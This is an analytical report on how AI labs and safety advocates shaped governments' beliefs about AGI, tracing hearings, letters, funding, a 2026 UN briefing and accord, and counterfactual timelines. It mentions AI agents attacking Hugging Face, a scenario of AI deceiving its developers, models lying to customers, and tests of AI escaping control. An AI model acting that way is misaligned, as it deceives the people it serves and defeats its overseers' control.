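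Amodei's evidence came from a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts of whether AI could help someone misuse biology. The researchers found that existing systems could supply some of the expertise that isn't in textbooks, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei thought there was a substantial risk that in two to three years systems would supply all of it if nobody added safeguards.

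He put loss of control in a separate, longer-term category. He wrote that it might sound like science fiction, but that he believed it was at least potentially real. He reminded senators that he had signed a statement about it, and advised them to address it indirectly, by dealing with nearer dangers as practice.

Amodei asked for mandatory testing before release, and accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. He also wanted more money for measuring AI's abilities, and tighter control of chips, chip-making machines and the models themselves. The rivalry with China was part of his argument for safety. He argued that abandoning AI in the United States would hand it to "adversaries who do not share our values", while controlling the supply chain would give the country enough "breathing room" to impose strict standards without losing its lead.

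Amodei also used his testimony to pass on to senators work by people in or near the safety community. He cited Senate testimony from that March by Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, who had once worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Amodei also named the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded, as a group developing tests of whether AI could escape control.

### Letters, staff and former insiders

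Advocates had their own ways of reaching officials. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk, Bengio and Russell signed it, but the labs didn't pause.

The letter did come up at the May Senate hearing, where Hawley asked each witness whether its signatories were right. Marcus, who had signed it, said he supported delaying a system's wide release until companies had shown it was safe. Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, but that the letter framed the issue wrongly. He preferred audits and safety standards to "a calendar-clock pause". So the advocates' letter led Altman to publicly discuss slowing down, even though he rejected its proposal.

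Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Bengio, Russell and Hinton. Safety advocates wrote the sentence, but the lab leaders' signatures made it much bigger news than another warning from academics would have been, so it is hard to credit the statement to either side alone.

Advocacy groups mostly commented on Amodei's July hearing from outside. In a Future of Life Institute statement, *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*, Aguirre (2023) praised the committee for consulting experts and urged Congress to regulate at once. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended the senators and witnesses for discussing existential risk seriously. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes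 expecting to collect a handful of quotations about existential risk and being surprised by how many there were.

Advocates also reached governments less publicly, by funding people and institutions. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had also given $55 million in 2019 to help start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, whose first director was Matheny. Fellows in congressional offices can decide which questions a senator asks and whom a committee invites. Outsiders rarely see that work, so it is hard to say how much it changed.

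In September 2024 the subcommittee heard from people who had left the labs or their boards, including William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Helen Toner, a Georgetown researcher who had sat on OpenAI's board and had earlier worked for Open Philanthropy (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Toner told the senators that the public badly misunderstood how seriously the companies took AGI. She said many insiders thought they might reach it in ten or twenty years, and some thought in as little as one to three. Toner, who had ties to the safety community, was confirming the labs' forecast to a sceptical audience more convincingly than the labs' own executives could.

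### What persuaded officials in 2023

A hearing or meeting shows only that officials listened to a lab. To show that the lab changed their beliefs, we need to see them say something different afterwards, and preferably explain why.

Blumenthal is the clearest American case. In May he took Altman's warning about superhuman machines to be about jobs, and said Congress could create ten new agencies and achieve little without giving them money and scientists. In July, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's second *Oversight of A.I.* volume (2024), he said he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency. He also spoke of "potentially even human extinction", and listed job losses as a separate danger.

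One of Blumenthal's reasons was that people in Connecticut and elsewhere kept telling him AI was "scary". He said he could describe its benefits, but the science-fiction image of a machine out of control held their attention. The witnesses' written testimony reinforced those fears, and he noted that many other experts had raised the threat to humanity's existence. He had also spoken privately with Altman before the May hearing ended, and agreed with him that the danger might be closer than many people realised.

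Blumenthal's belief probably changed, but the labs and the advocates both contributed. Of the three witnesses whose testimony he mentioned, one ran a lab and two had signed the letter asking labs to pause. His constituents' fears came partly from films and from using chatbots.

Hawley heard much of the same testimony and believed that AI would be powerful, but he feared the companies more than the technology. He listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and his "true nightmare" was a world in which two or three AI companies had become governments unto themselves. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) emphasizes his questions about large technology companies, supply chains and jobs sent abroad.

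On 4 May 2023 Vice-President Kamala Harris met Altman, Amodei and the heads of Google and Microsoft at the White House. President Biden joined them briefly and said their work had enormous potential and enormous danger. In July seven companies, including the three labs or their owners, promised the White House that they would test their models and share information about risks. Blumenthal called the promises "unspecific and unenforceable". In October Biden signed an executive order on AI.

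Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had been impressed by fake images of himself and his dog, and by hearing how software can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Reed's account shouldn't count for too much, since aides may favor details that make a good story. But he credited demonstrations and a film rather than an argument from Altman or a letter from the Future of Life Institute.

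In Britain, a government policy paper in March 2023 mentioned existential risk from AGI only in passing, as an unlikely danger to monitor. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street, and the official account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. He soon announced an international summit on AI safety. In a speech that October he quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction to explain why he took the most extreme risks seriously.

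Sunak's speech is the best evidence that something written by advocates influenced a head of government. But he introduced the sentence as the view of leading experts, and some of those experts were the lab leaders he had met a week before the sentence was published. A statement signed only by the staff of safety organisations probably wouldn't have had the same authority.

The labs didn't need advocates to get these meetings. Politicians wanted to meet the makers of a product that millions of voters were using, and they invited IBM and Microsoft too. But advocates had done much to put the dangers of AGI on the agenda, which made the meetings unusual. Without the open letters and the scientists who supported them, officials might have asked Altman and Amodei mainly about jobs, elections and copyright.

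### From licences to a race with China

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law that included licences for advanced AI, much as Altman had suggested. Microsoft supported the framework, and its president called it "a strong and positive step" in his testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023). Congress never passed such a law, even though companies it would have regulated had asked for one.

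By 2025 the labs were dealing with Donald Trump, who wanted less regulation and revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The next day Altman, Masayoshi Son and Larry Ellison of Oracle joined him to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Son said AGI was coming very soon, and Altman was pleased that it would be built in America. OpenAI promised American leadership and hundreds of thousands of jobs in its announcement, which still ended with the hope that AGI would benefit all of humanity. The labs were now talking about AGI itself, which Altman had largely avoided in 2023, and saying much less about danger.

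In March 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both advised the White House on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI wanted to protect "the freedom to access and benefit from AGI" from autocratic governments and from layers of American laws. It cited DeepSeek, whose model had alarmed investors that January, as proof that the American lead was narrowing. It asked for relief from state AI laws, permission to train on copyrighted works, and faster building of infrastructure. Anthropic predicted that systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked for tighter export controls on chips and 50 more gigawatts of electricity by 2027, but also for government testing of models for national security risks.

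In May 2025 Altman testified again, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead, though two years earlier he had proposed a licensing agency. In June Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee on competition with China that extremely powerful systems would arrive within about eighteen months, and he asked for both export controls and safety testing.

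By 2025, OpenAI had changed its request more than its forecast. In both 2023 and 2025 it said AGI was coming, but it first used this to argue for a regulator and later to argue for the need to win. Anthropic kept both arguments. Both companies must have known that the new administration would prefer the argument about winning. In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI's opportunities, not AI safety.

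The labs were also spending more on influence. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. In August 2025 Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with over $100 million that opposes strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports such rules. These totals were small beside those of the largest technology companies, and the spending didn't always get results. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although OpenAI had asked for something similar to the ban.

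### Aschenbrenner and the Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner belonged to both the AI safety community and an AI lab. He worked for FTX's charitable fund, which paid for research on catastrophic risks, and then joined the OpenAI team trying to control superhuman AI. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay addressed partly to Americans working in national security.

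Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He estimated that computing power and better algorithms were each adding about half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) a year, or tenfold together, which is within the range of Amodei's figures from 2023. On this trend, he argued, AI would make another jump as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Hundreds of millions of automated researchers could then compress a decade of progress into a year, and whoever had the result would have an overwhelming military advantage. He expected the US government to take over the work by 2027 or 2028, and thought the government would need a healthy lead over China to have time for safety.

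Aschenbrenner took the extrapolation in his essay from the labs, and the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. His security argument resembles what Amodei had told the Senate, but is much more urgent. Counting the essay as either a lab's message or an advocate's would be misleading.

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a new proposal first among its recommendations, calling on Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI and acquire it. Aschenbrenner's essay, which also used the Manhattan Project as a model, had appeared five months earlier. But the recommendation doesn't name him, and Altman had proposed a Manhattan Project for AI to Musk in 2015. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, defended the proposal with the general argument that countries that exploit new technology first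 can shift the balance of power. Aschenbrenner may well have influenced the commission, but the timing and the shared comparison don't prove it.

Safety advocates weren't united behind a Manhattan Project for AGI either. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, writing with Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argued that such a project would provoke China and make the world less stable.

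In May 2025, Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues had published the month before. In it, a race with China leads companies and governments to ignore signs that their AI is deceiving them. When Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause AI development, Vance replied that China might not pause too, and that Americans could then end up enslaved to Chinese AI.

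Vance had read a scenario that safety advocates wrote as a warning, and he responded by talking about the danger of losing the race. He was already hostile to talk of safety, so the scenario may not have given him this opinion. But his remarks show that the advocates could reach the highest level of government without a lab's help, and that an official could read their warning and still believe in the race.

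### The Security Council and the White House accord

Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Council had held its first meeting on AI in 2023, so the labs weren't introducing the subject.

The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" couldn't make the most important decisions. The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* reports that he recommended what he called a middle path between blind optimism and "doomerism". He also said that the industry mustn't accept too much risk just because the benefits seemed too important to slow down. Sixteen months earlier, he had been much more worried about government approval.

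Amodei made more specific requests. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, agree on common standards for testing models, and set up ways to verify compliance and report serious accidents. He warned, as he had in 2023, that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, but he could now cite a recent attack by AI agents.

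In the same meeting, Bengio said that governments shouldn't accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, because the race was "the product of choices" the companies had made, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. This is close to the main disagreement between the labs and many safety advocates. Both can describe the same danger to the same fifteen governments, but the labs present competition as a fact that governments must manage rather than as a result of the labs' own choices.

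The governments mostly repeated what they already believed. France called for an international framework, and Britain said it couldn't leave public protection to technology companies. China supported stronger rules. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. He said he would never "stifle" something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Hassabis had made a similar comparison in 2025, but people have compared AI with the Industrial Revolution for years, so Trump did not necessarily get it from a lab.

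Six days after the briefing, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg signed in person, as did the heads of Google and Nvidia, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but didn't sign. The companies promised four layers of control:

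1. They will monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and try to make sure that models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it too.
4. An independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The third layer resembles Amodei's proposal that month for outside evaluators inside the labs, which Altman had promised to match. So a lab leader's idea reached a president in less than three weeks. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord isn't a law and doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing. The companies left open the possibility of one day turning the steps into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating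 ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The wording about hacking probably came more from the summer's incidents than from any speech. Trump had earlier dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", and he didn't say that Amodei or anyone else had convinced him that people could lose control of the technology. At the signing he expressed a belief he had held all along. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, adding that there would probably be no second place.

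On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows, and gave officials 60 days to propose a definition. He told the United Nations that he preferred the new term because "artificial" made the technology sound "fake". "Superintelligence" was also the title of Bostrom's 2014 book.

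## Would the labs exist without the early AI safety community?

DeepMind would probably exist today without the early AI safety community, but OpenAI and Anthropic probably wouldn't. Other companies would still have built powerful language models, perhaps one to four years later, and would have taken longer to tell governments that AGI would decide the future of nations. These are rough guesses, but we know who funded the labs, who joined them and what their competitors were building, which makes some answers much more plausible than others.

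### Three answers

Landau-Taylor and Torres both blame the safety community for starting the race, and some people in that community partly agree. Alexander Berger, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, said in a 2021 interview that the scientist Michael Nielsen thought effective altruists' worry about AI had helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger didn't say Nielsen was right but thought the movement had given the possibility too little attention. Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", though he blamed the people who launched it, not the writers who had alarmed them.

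William Kiely, who considered the question after reading Mallaby's biography of Hassabis and Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, thinks several companies would have raced to build AGI anyway. He agrees that the safety community was a major influence on OpenAI, but he thinks other founders would have pitched a rival to DeepMind in some other way.

David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, thinks that without the community, AI would have started more slowly and the companies would have cared much less about safety. Some of Yudkowsky's admirers similarly count his influence as a success, because they think AGI would otherwise have come from finance, or from large technology companies with no interest in the dangers.

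These views conflict less than they seem to, because "the race" can mean either the specific race that began when OpenAI set out to beat Google or any race to AGI. The safety community could have caused that specific race even if another would have started a few years later.

### Altman's praise for Yudkowsky

Altman is the most prominent person to credit the safety community with speeding up AGI. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) records his tweet of 3 February 2023 that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window" (the range of ideas that people consider respectable), and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

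Altman may not have been entirely serious. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) reports that he also suggested Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this, which a reader could take as trolling. Yudkowsky was unlikely to welcome the compliment, since according to TIME (2023) he had announced the previous April that he put humanity's chances of survival at 0%. Later that February, Altman posted a selfie with him and the musician Grimes.

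Even if the remark was a taunt, it could still be accurate, and Altman may have meant some of the praise. Three weeks later, he argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve gradually. Someone who believes that could sincerely thank a person for helping AGI arrive sooner.

Altman's claim about DeepMind fits Hagey's account, in which Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Thiel. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with a role in that introduction. But Altman took no part in the deal, so he was repeating something he had heard. His claim that Yudkowsky got people interested in AGI is harder to check, because Altman wrote about AGI a year before his 2015 posts drew on Yudkowsky.

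Altman's claim about OpenAI is the most valuable, because he made the decision to start it himself and founders rarely share credit with a critic. Yudkowsky said in December 2022 that, as far as he could remember, they had never met, so he must have influenced Altman mainly through his writing or through people who had read it. Altman has also explained the decision without mentioning Yudkowsky. When asked for "the Sam Altman reason" for starting OpenAI in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he began with a belief about building AGI that he said he already held by then.

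The weakest part of the remark is "more than anyone else". It can be true only if starting DeepMind and OpenAI did more for AGI than anything else, including the invention of the Transformer, and Altman had an obvious interest in thinking so. He also didn't claim that nobody would have founded a similar company without Yudkowsky. So his remark is decent evidence that Yudkowsky influenced OpenAI's founding, but poor evidence of how long AGI would have taken without him.

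### Where the money mattered

The table lists the best-known payments to the three labs from people in or close to the safety community. It includes Thiel and Musk, who had early ties to the community, though it is doubtful that they count as members.

| Date | Lab | Money linked to the safety community | Other money at the time | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind | About $2.25 million from Thiel's Founders Fund | Very little | About $650 million from Google in 2014, then almost $1 billion a year |
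| About 2011–13 | DeepMind | About $5 million from Musk; an undisclosed sum from Tallinn | Horizons Ventures and others; reportedly over $50 million from all investors before the sale | As above |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years from Open Philanthropy | Roughly $105 million from Musk and other donors over OpenAI's early years | $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and about $13 billion by 2023 |
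| May 2021 | Anthropic | Most of a $124 million round led by Tallinn, with Moskovitz taking part; individual sums undisclosed | Eric Schmidt and others in the same round | Hundreds of millions from Google by early 2023 |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | $500 million from FTX | About $80 million from others in the same round | Up to $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google, agreed in autumn 2023 |

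Thiel's investment in DeepMind was the smallest of the known sums but probably the hardest to replace, because Hassabis had no other serious offer. By the time Musk and Tallinn invested, DeepMind had staff and a well-known backer, so it could probably have replaced their money. Their advice and contacts may have mattered more than the money.

Open Philanthropy's grant gave OpenAI $10 million a year. OpenAI spent roughly $30 million in 2017, so losing the grant would have hurt, but it had other rich donors. Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from its partnership with the lab than from the money, and Karnofsky got a seat on OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

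The answer for OpenAI depends on whether Musk counts as part of the safety community. Musk has claimed he gave about $100 million, though Fortune (2023) notes that people later doubted the figure. OpenAI says he gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. Even by OpenAI's figures, Musk and Open Philanthropy together supplied about half of its donations. No other donor had offered to lead the project in 2015, so OpenAI depended on Musk for leadership as well as money.

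FTX supplied about 70% of the $704 million that Anthropic raised before ChatGPT came out. Ordinary investors were also backing well-known AI researchers, but with smaller sums. In 2022, the Canadian language-model company Cohere raised $125 million in one round; Adept, whose founders included two inventors of the Transformer, raised $65 million; and Inflection, which Mustafa Suleyman had just co-founded, raised $225 million. Anthropic's founders had helped build GPT-3, so they could probably have raised a similar amount. Without FTX, Anthropic would still have existed, but perhaps with half the computing power or less.

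After ChatGPT's release, money linked to the community was easy to replace. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its administrators sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. By then, Amazon and Google had promised to invest several times that much in Anthropic.

### The people who joined the labs

The community also supplied people to the labs. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* lists several kinds of indirect help, including job recommendations from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, research training, and researchers from Bostrom's institute at Oxford who took jobs at DeepMind. Most of these people went to the labs to make AI safer, but some of their work also made it more useful.

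The best example is learning from human feedback. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Shane Legg and three colleagues published a method for teaching a program a goal that nobody can easily write down:

1. The program makes two attempts at a task.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. A second network learns to predict which attempts people prefer.
4. The program practises until the second network gives its attempts high scores.

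"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences," a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, described a way to train an AI by having people choose between pairs of short video clips of its behavior. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour. Christiano was interested in the method because an AI that learns what people want might be less likely to pursue something else. OpenAI later applied it to language models. In 2022, its researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT came out that November, and this training was one of the main reasons ordinary people could use it.

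But training machines on people's judgements is older than the 2017 paper, and by 2021 Google was tuning its chatbot on ratings from paid reviewers. Christiano and his colleagues probably brought the method into language models earlier than others would have, perhaps by a year or two.

Some of the most valuable recruits came from outside the community. Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever to help found OpenAI (Fortune, 2023), and says his friendship with Larry Page ended largely because he poached Sutskever from Google (Mollman, 2023). Sutskever learned to build neural networks from Geoffrey Hinton, not from Yudkowsky. The community contributed indirectly, by helping to shape the mission that made OpenAI, then a charity, attractive to Sutskever even though Google wanted to keep him.

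Some alignment researchers think the early safety community had influence far out of proportion to its size. They argue that because hardly any machine-learning researchers took AGI seriously before 2020, the community did a much larger share of the work by people trying to build AGI than of AI research as a whole. Those people worked out what to try next. This argument is plausible for the 2010s, but its supporters may exaggerate the community's importance by counting Sutskever and Hassabis as members, though both got their ambition to build AGI elsewhere.

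Anthropic also shows that people who change labs because they are worried can still speed up a race. The founders took their knowledge of GPT-3 to a new company, and the number of leading AGI labs rose from two to three. OpenAI lost some of its best researchers, so the net effect on the race was probably smaller in 2021 than by 2024, when Anthropic's competitive models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Google.

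### A world without Yudkowsky

Manheim has written a fictional history in which Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, Hinton and Russell never became worried, and nobody took AGI seriously outside science fiction. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed. In outline, his story goes like this:

1. The 2012 image-recognition breakthrough still happens, but companies build large data centres years later than they really did.
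2. Researchers invent the Transformer to improve translation. They like it because it is easy to run on many chips, and nobody calls it a step towards general intelligence.
3. Cloud companies sell the first large language models as dull office infrastructure. Training them on people's preferences is expensive, so hardly anyone does it.
4. Businesses adopt the models widely in 2025 to answer customers and negotiate prices. When a model lies to customers or invents a contract clause, the companies add dashboards to monitor it.
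5. Hobbyists discover that much larger models work much better. The big companies quietly copy them, and by early 2027 they are spending billions of dollars on more modern chips.
6. AI then improves very quickly, and people start to worry about safety only after they have handed much of the economy to machines.

Manheim admits that "none of this is evidence". He wrote the story to challenge an assumption he considers equally fictional, that without Yudkowsky the AI industry would have grown more slowly and we would have had more time to make AI safe. In his story the slow start gives nobody extra time for that, because nobody has noticed the problem. This is a fair point against people who count every year of delay as a benefit.

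However, Manheim's story removes all belief in AGI, which is much more than the safety community. Kurzweil, Hassabis and Legg didn't get their interest in general AI from people who feared it. Without the alarm and the organisations that promoted it, they would still have been interested, and some of them would have started AGI companies. His story therefore makes the industry's start look slower and quieter than it probably would have been if only the safety community were missing.

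The sudden acceleration in steps 5 and 6 also depends on convenient events. Manheim imagines European regulators pushing ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, to license its technology to Intel, Nvidia and others. That push has nothing to do with Yudkowsky. Nvidia designs chips but doesn't manufacture them, and even a manufacturer would need years to learn to make ASML's machines. Without the licensing, the late starters might not get enough chips to catch up.

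Late starters benefit from better hardware, but this accounts for only part of the progress. At the growth rates that Amodei gave the Senate in 2023, chips would become 4 to 16 times faster over four years, while the number used in training would grow by a factor of 16 to 625. A company that started four years late would automatically benefit from the faster chips, but it would still have to buy the extra ones. Part of Manheim's sudden leap would therefore take several years, because factories and data centres would have to be built.

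### Would rivals to DeepMind have appeared anyway?

Kiely begins by conceding a lot. He thinks Musk came to see AI as hugely important largely because of Bostrom and the safety community, and he cites a 2018 email in which Greg Brockman told Musk that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Some members of the community also approved of OpenAI, and Kiely points out that Tegmark's 2017 book treated its founding as good news.

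He then makes three claims for why similar companies would have appeared regardless:

1. AI was always going to be very important eventually, even if most people hadn't noticed.
2. In a market economy, several firms would eventually compete to build it.
3. People like to think they are good, so the founders of a rival would have found a noble reason for it, such as preventing a monopoly.

The first claim is probably true but doesn't address timing. The second is convincing once AI makes money, and by about 2020 a company could sell a useful language model. It is much less convincing for 2015, when Meta, Amazon and Alibaba had plenty of money but didn't make AGI their goal. Kiely says that the rivals might have come "on a different timeline", and critics of the community could reply that their complaint is about the timeline.

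His third claim is the most interesting for the AGI narrative. A founder who wanted to break Google's monopoly could have raised money without saying that AGI would be the most important invention in history. Mistral later raised money in a similar way, by promising Europe an alternative to American companies. So a rival to DeepMind might have appeared at about the same time but told governments something quite different.

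Musk's behaviour after he left OpenAI seems to support Kiely. According to OpenAI, he left in 2018 "to build an AGI competitor within Tesla" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez 2025). But Musk had already read Bostrom and talked to Hassabis by then, so we can't tell from his case what a founder without those influences would have done.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas are better evidence. Shazeer co-invented the Transformer, and neither man has known ties to the safety community. At Google they worked on Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that the company described in January 2020, four months before OpenAI published GPT-3. Google wouldn't release it to the public, so they left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to everyone in September 2022, about ten weeks before ChatGPT. GPT-3 probably made investors readier to fund them, but they were already working on chatbots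 before it came out.

### How long would the delay have been?

We can estimate the delay by imagining a world without Yudkowsky's warnings, Bostrom's book, and the funders and organisations that worried about AI. Kurzweil, Hassabis, Hinton's students and Google's money are all still there. OpenAI as we know it probably doesn't exist, and neither does Anthropic.

Without the early AI safety community, AI systems like the ones we have would probably have arrived one to four years later, and two years is a reasonable middle guess. A delay shorter than a year is unlikely because DeepMind might have lost a year or two at the start, OpenAI's researchers wouldn't have pursued scale together, and big companies had ignored Baidu's 2017 results. Google also had the ingredients for ChatGPT but had been reluctant to release a chatbot.

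A delay longer than four years is also hard to defend, because several companies could already afford to train a model like GPT-3, and the cost was falling. As more groups became able to build such a model, it would have mattered less that any one of them hadn't. By 2024, a hedge fund such as Liang Wenfeng's or a well-funded start-up could have built something similar without anyone's permission. Shazeer and De Freitas would also have been looking for money.

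Other people's guesses vary more widely. Scott Alexander argued in 2023 that OpenAI had left alignment researchers much less time. He noted that forecasters on Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, though he suspected they had overreacted. The change also reflects the forecasters' surprise, so it doesn't measure how long the technology would have taken without OpenAI. One of Alexander's readers doubted that OpenAI had sped anything up by more than 12 months.

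Luck affects these estimates too. Willison, citing Forbes, notes that OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. If one decision could have moved the AI boom by months, a half-year difference between two imagined histories means very little. An early lab can also slow others down, as Altman hoped to do with a free model in 2022, so some of OpenAI's competitors might have grown faster without it.

The delay in *speaking* about AGI would probably have been longer, at two to eight years. Politicians began to listen to the labs only after ChatGPT, so we start with the delay of one to four years in building and add the time a successful AI company would have taken to start describing its products as the road to AGI. Zuckerberg took 14 months after ChatGPT and Alibaba's chief executive took more than two years, and both could copy OpenAI's language. A company that had to invent this language, or borrow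 it from Kurzweil, might have needed one to four years. Governments would then have heard the labs' AGI narrative sometime between 2025 and 2031, instead of in 2023.

A delay at the lower end of the range is more likely if Hassabis would have talked about AGI more publicly once Google's chatbots succeeded, or if Masayoshi Son would have found another company to fund. A delay at the higher end is more likely if the leading companies would have been like Mistral and sold their models as software. DeepMind's founders would have kept telling their investors and colleagues about AGI, so the delay applies mainly to what the public and officials heard.

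Both ranges are for removing the whole community at once. Removing only Bostrom's book would change much less, since Altman had also read Yudkowsky. Removing only Yudkowsky might still leave Bostrom, who was writing about superintelligence by the late 1990s. Removing only the money would probably have slowed DeepMind's first years and Anthropic's first two, but it wouldn't have stopped Altman from writing to Musk.

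## Do AGI claims depend on safety advocates today?

If all safety advocates outside the labs stopped speaking out, the labs would probably still say that AGI is near and will decide the future of nations. The labs' warnings about losing control of AI would probably weaken more than these claims, although accidents and the labs' own staff now also prompt many of those warnings. Advocates therefore seem to add little by repeating the labs' forecasts and considerably more by explaining what could go wrong.

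### What silence would mean

If MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and independent writers all stopped talking about AGI, Bostrom's book would still be on sale. The labs would keep their staff, including people who joined because they were worried about AI. Amodei would keep writing essays, because this scenario counts Anthropic as a lab.

Lab leaders might then talk about AGI less, perhaps because nobody was pressing them about it, or they might say the same things but persuade fewer people. A minister may discount a company's claims until someone with no product to sell confirms them, as Helen Toner did for the Senate in 2024.

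### A small model

Suppose a government can come to believe that AGI matters in three ways, each of which succeeds or fails separately:

- a is the chance that advocates convince it.
- l is the chance that lab leaders convince it while advocates are also speaking.
- c is the chance that it becomes convinced by seeing what AI can do.

The fourth number, d, is the labs' marginal dependence. If advocates stopped speaking out, the labs' chance of convincing the government would fall from l to l(1 − d). That chance is unchanged if d = 0 and zero if d = 1.

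With advocates speaking, the government stays unconvinced only if all three routes fail, which has a probability of (1 − a)(1 − l)(1 − c). Without them, that probability is (1 − l(1 − d))(1 − c). Advocacy therefore adds the difference to the chance that the government believes:

(1 − c) × [(1 − l(1 − d)) − (1 − a)(1 − l)]

The part in square brackets simplifies to a(1 − l) + ld. The first term is the chance that advocates convince a government the labs would have failed to convince. The second term is what advocates add by making the labs more persuasive.

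In this example with invented numbers, a = 0.2, l = 0.6 and c = 0.5. If d = 0, the bracket is 0.4 − 0.32 = 0.08, so advocacy adds 0.04 and raises the government's chance of believing from 80% to 84%. If d = 0.8, the labs alone have a 0.12 chance of convincing the government. The bracket is then 0.88 − 0.32 = 0.56, so advocacy adds 0.28 and raises the chance of believing from 56% to 84%.

The table keeps a and l the same and changes the other two numbers.

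| Chance that AI's abilities alone convince the government (c) | Added by advocacy if d = 0 | If d = 0.4 | If d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.288 | 0.504 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.056 |

The labs' dependence on advocates matters much more when AI is unimpressive. Raising d from 0 to 0.8 adds 43 percentage points to the effect of advocacy in the top row, but less than five in the bottom row, because there the government would probably have believed anyway.

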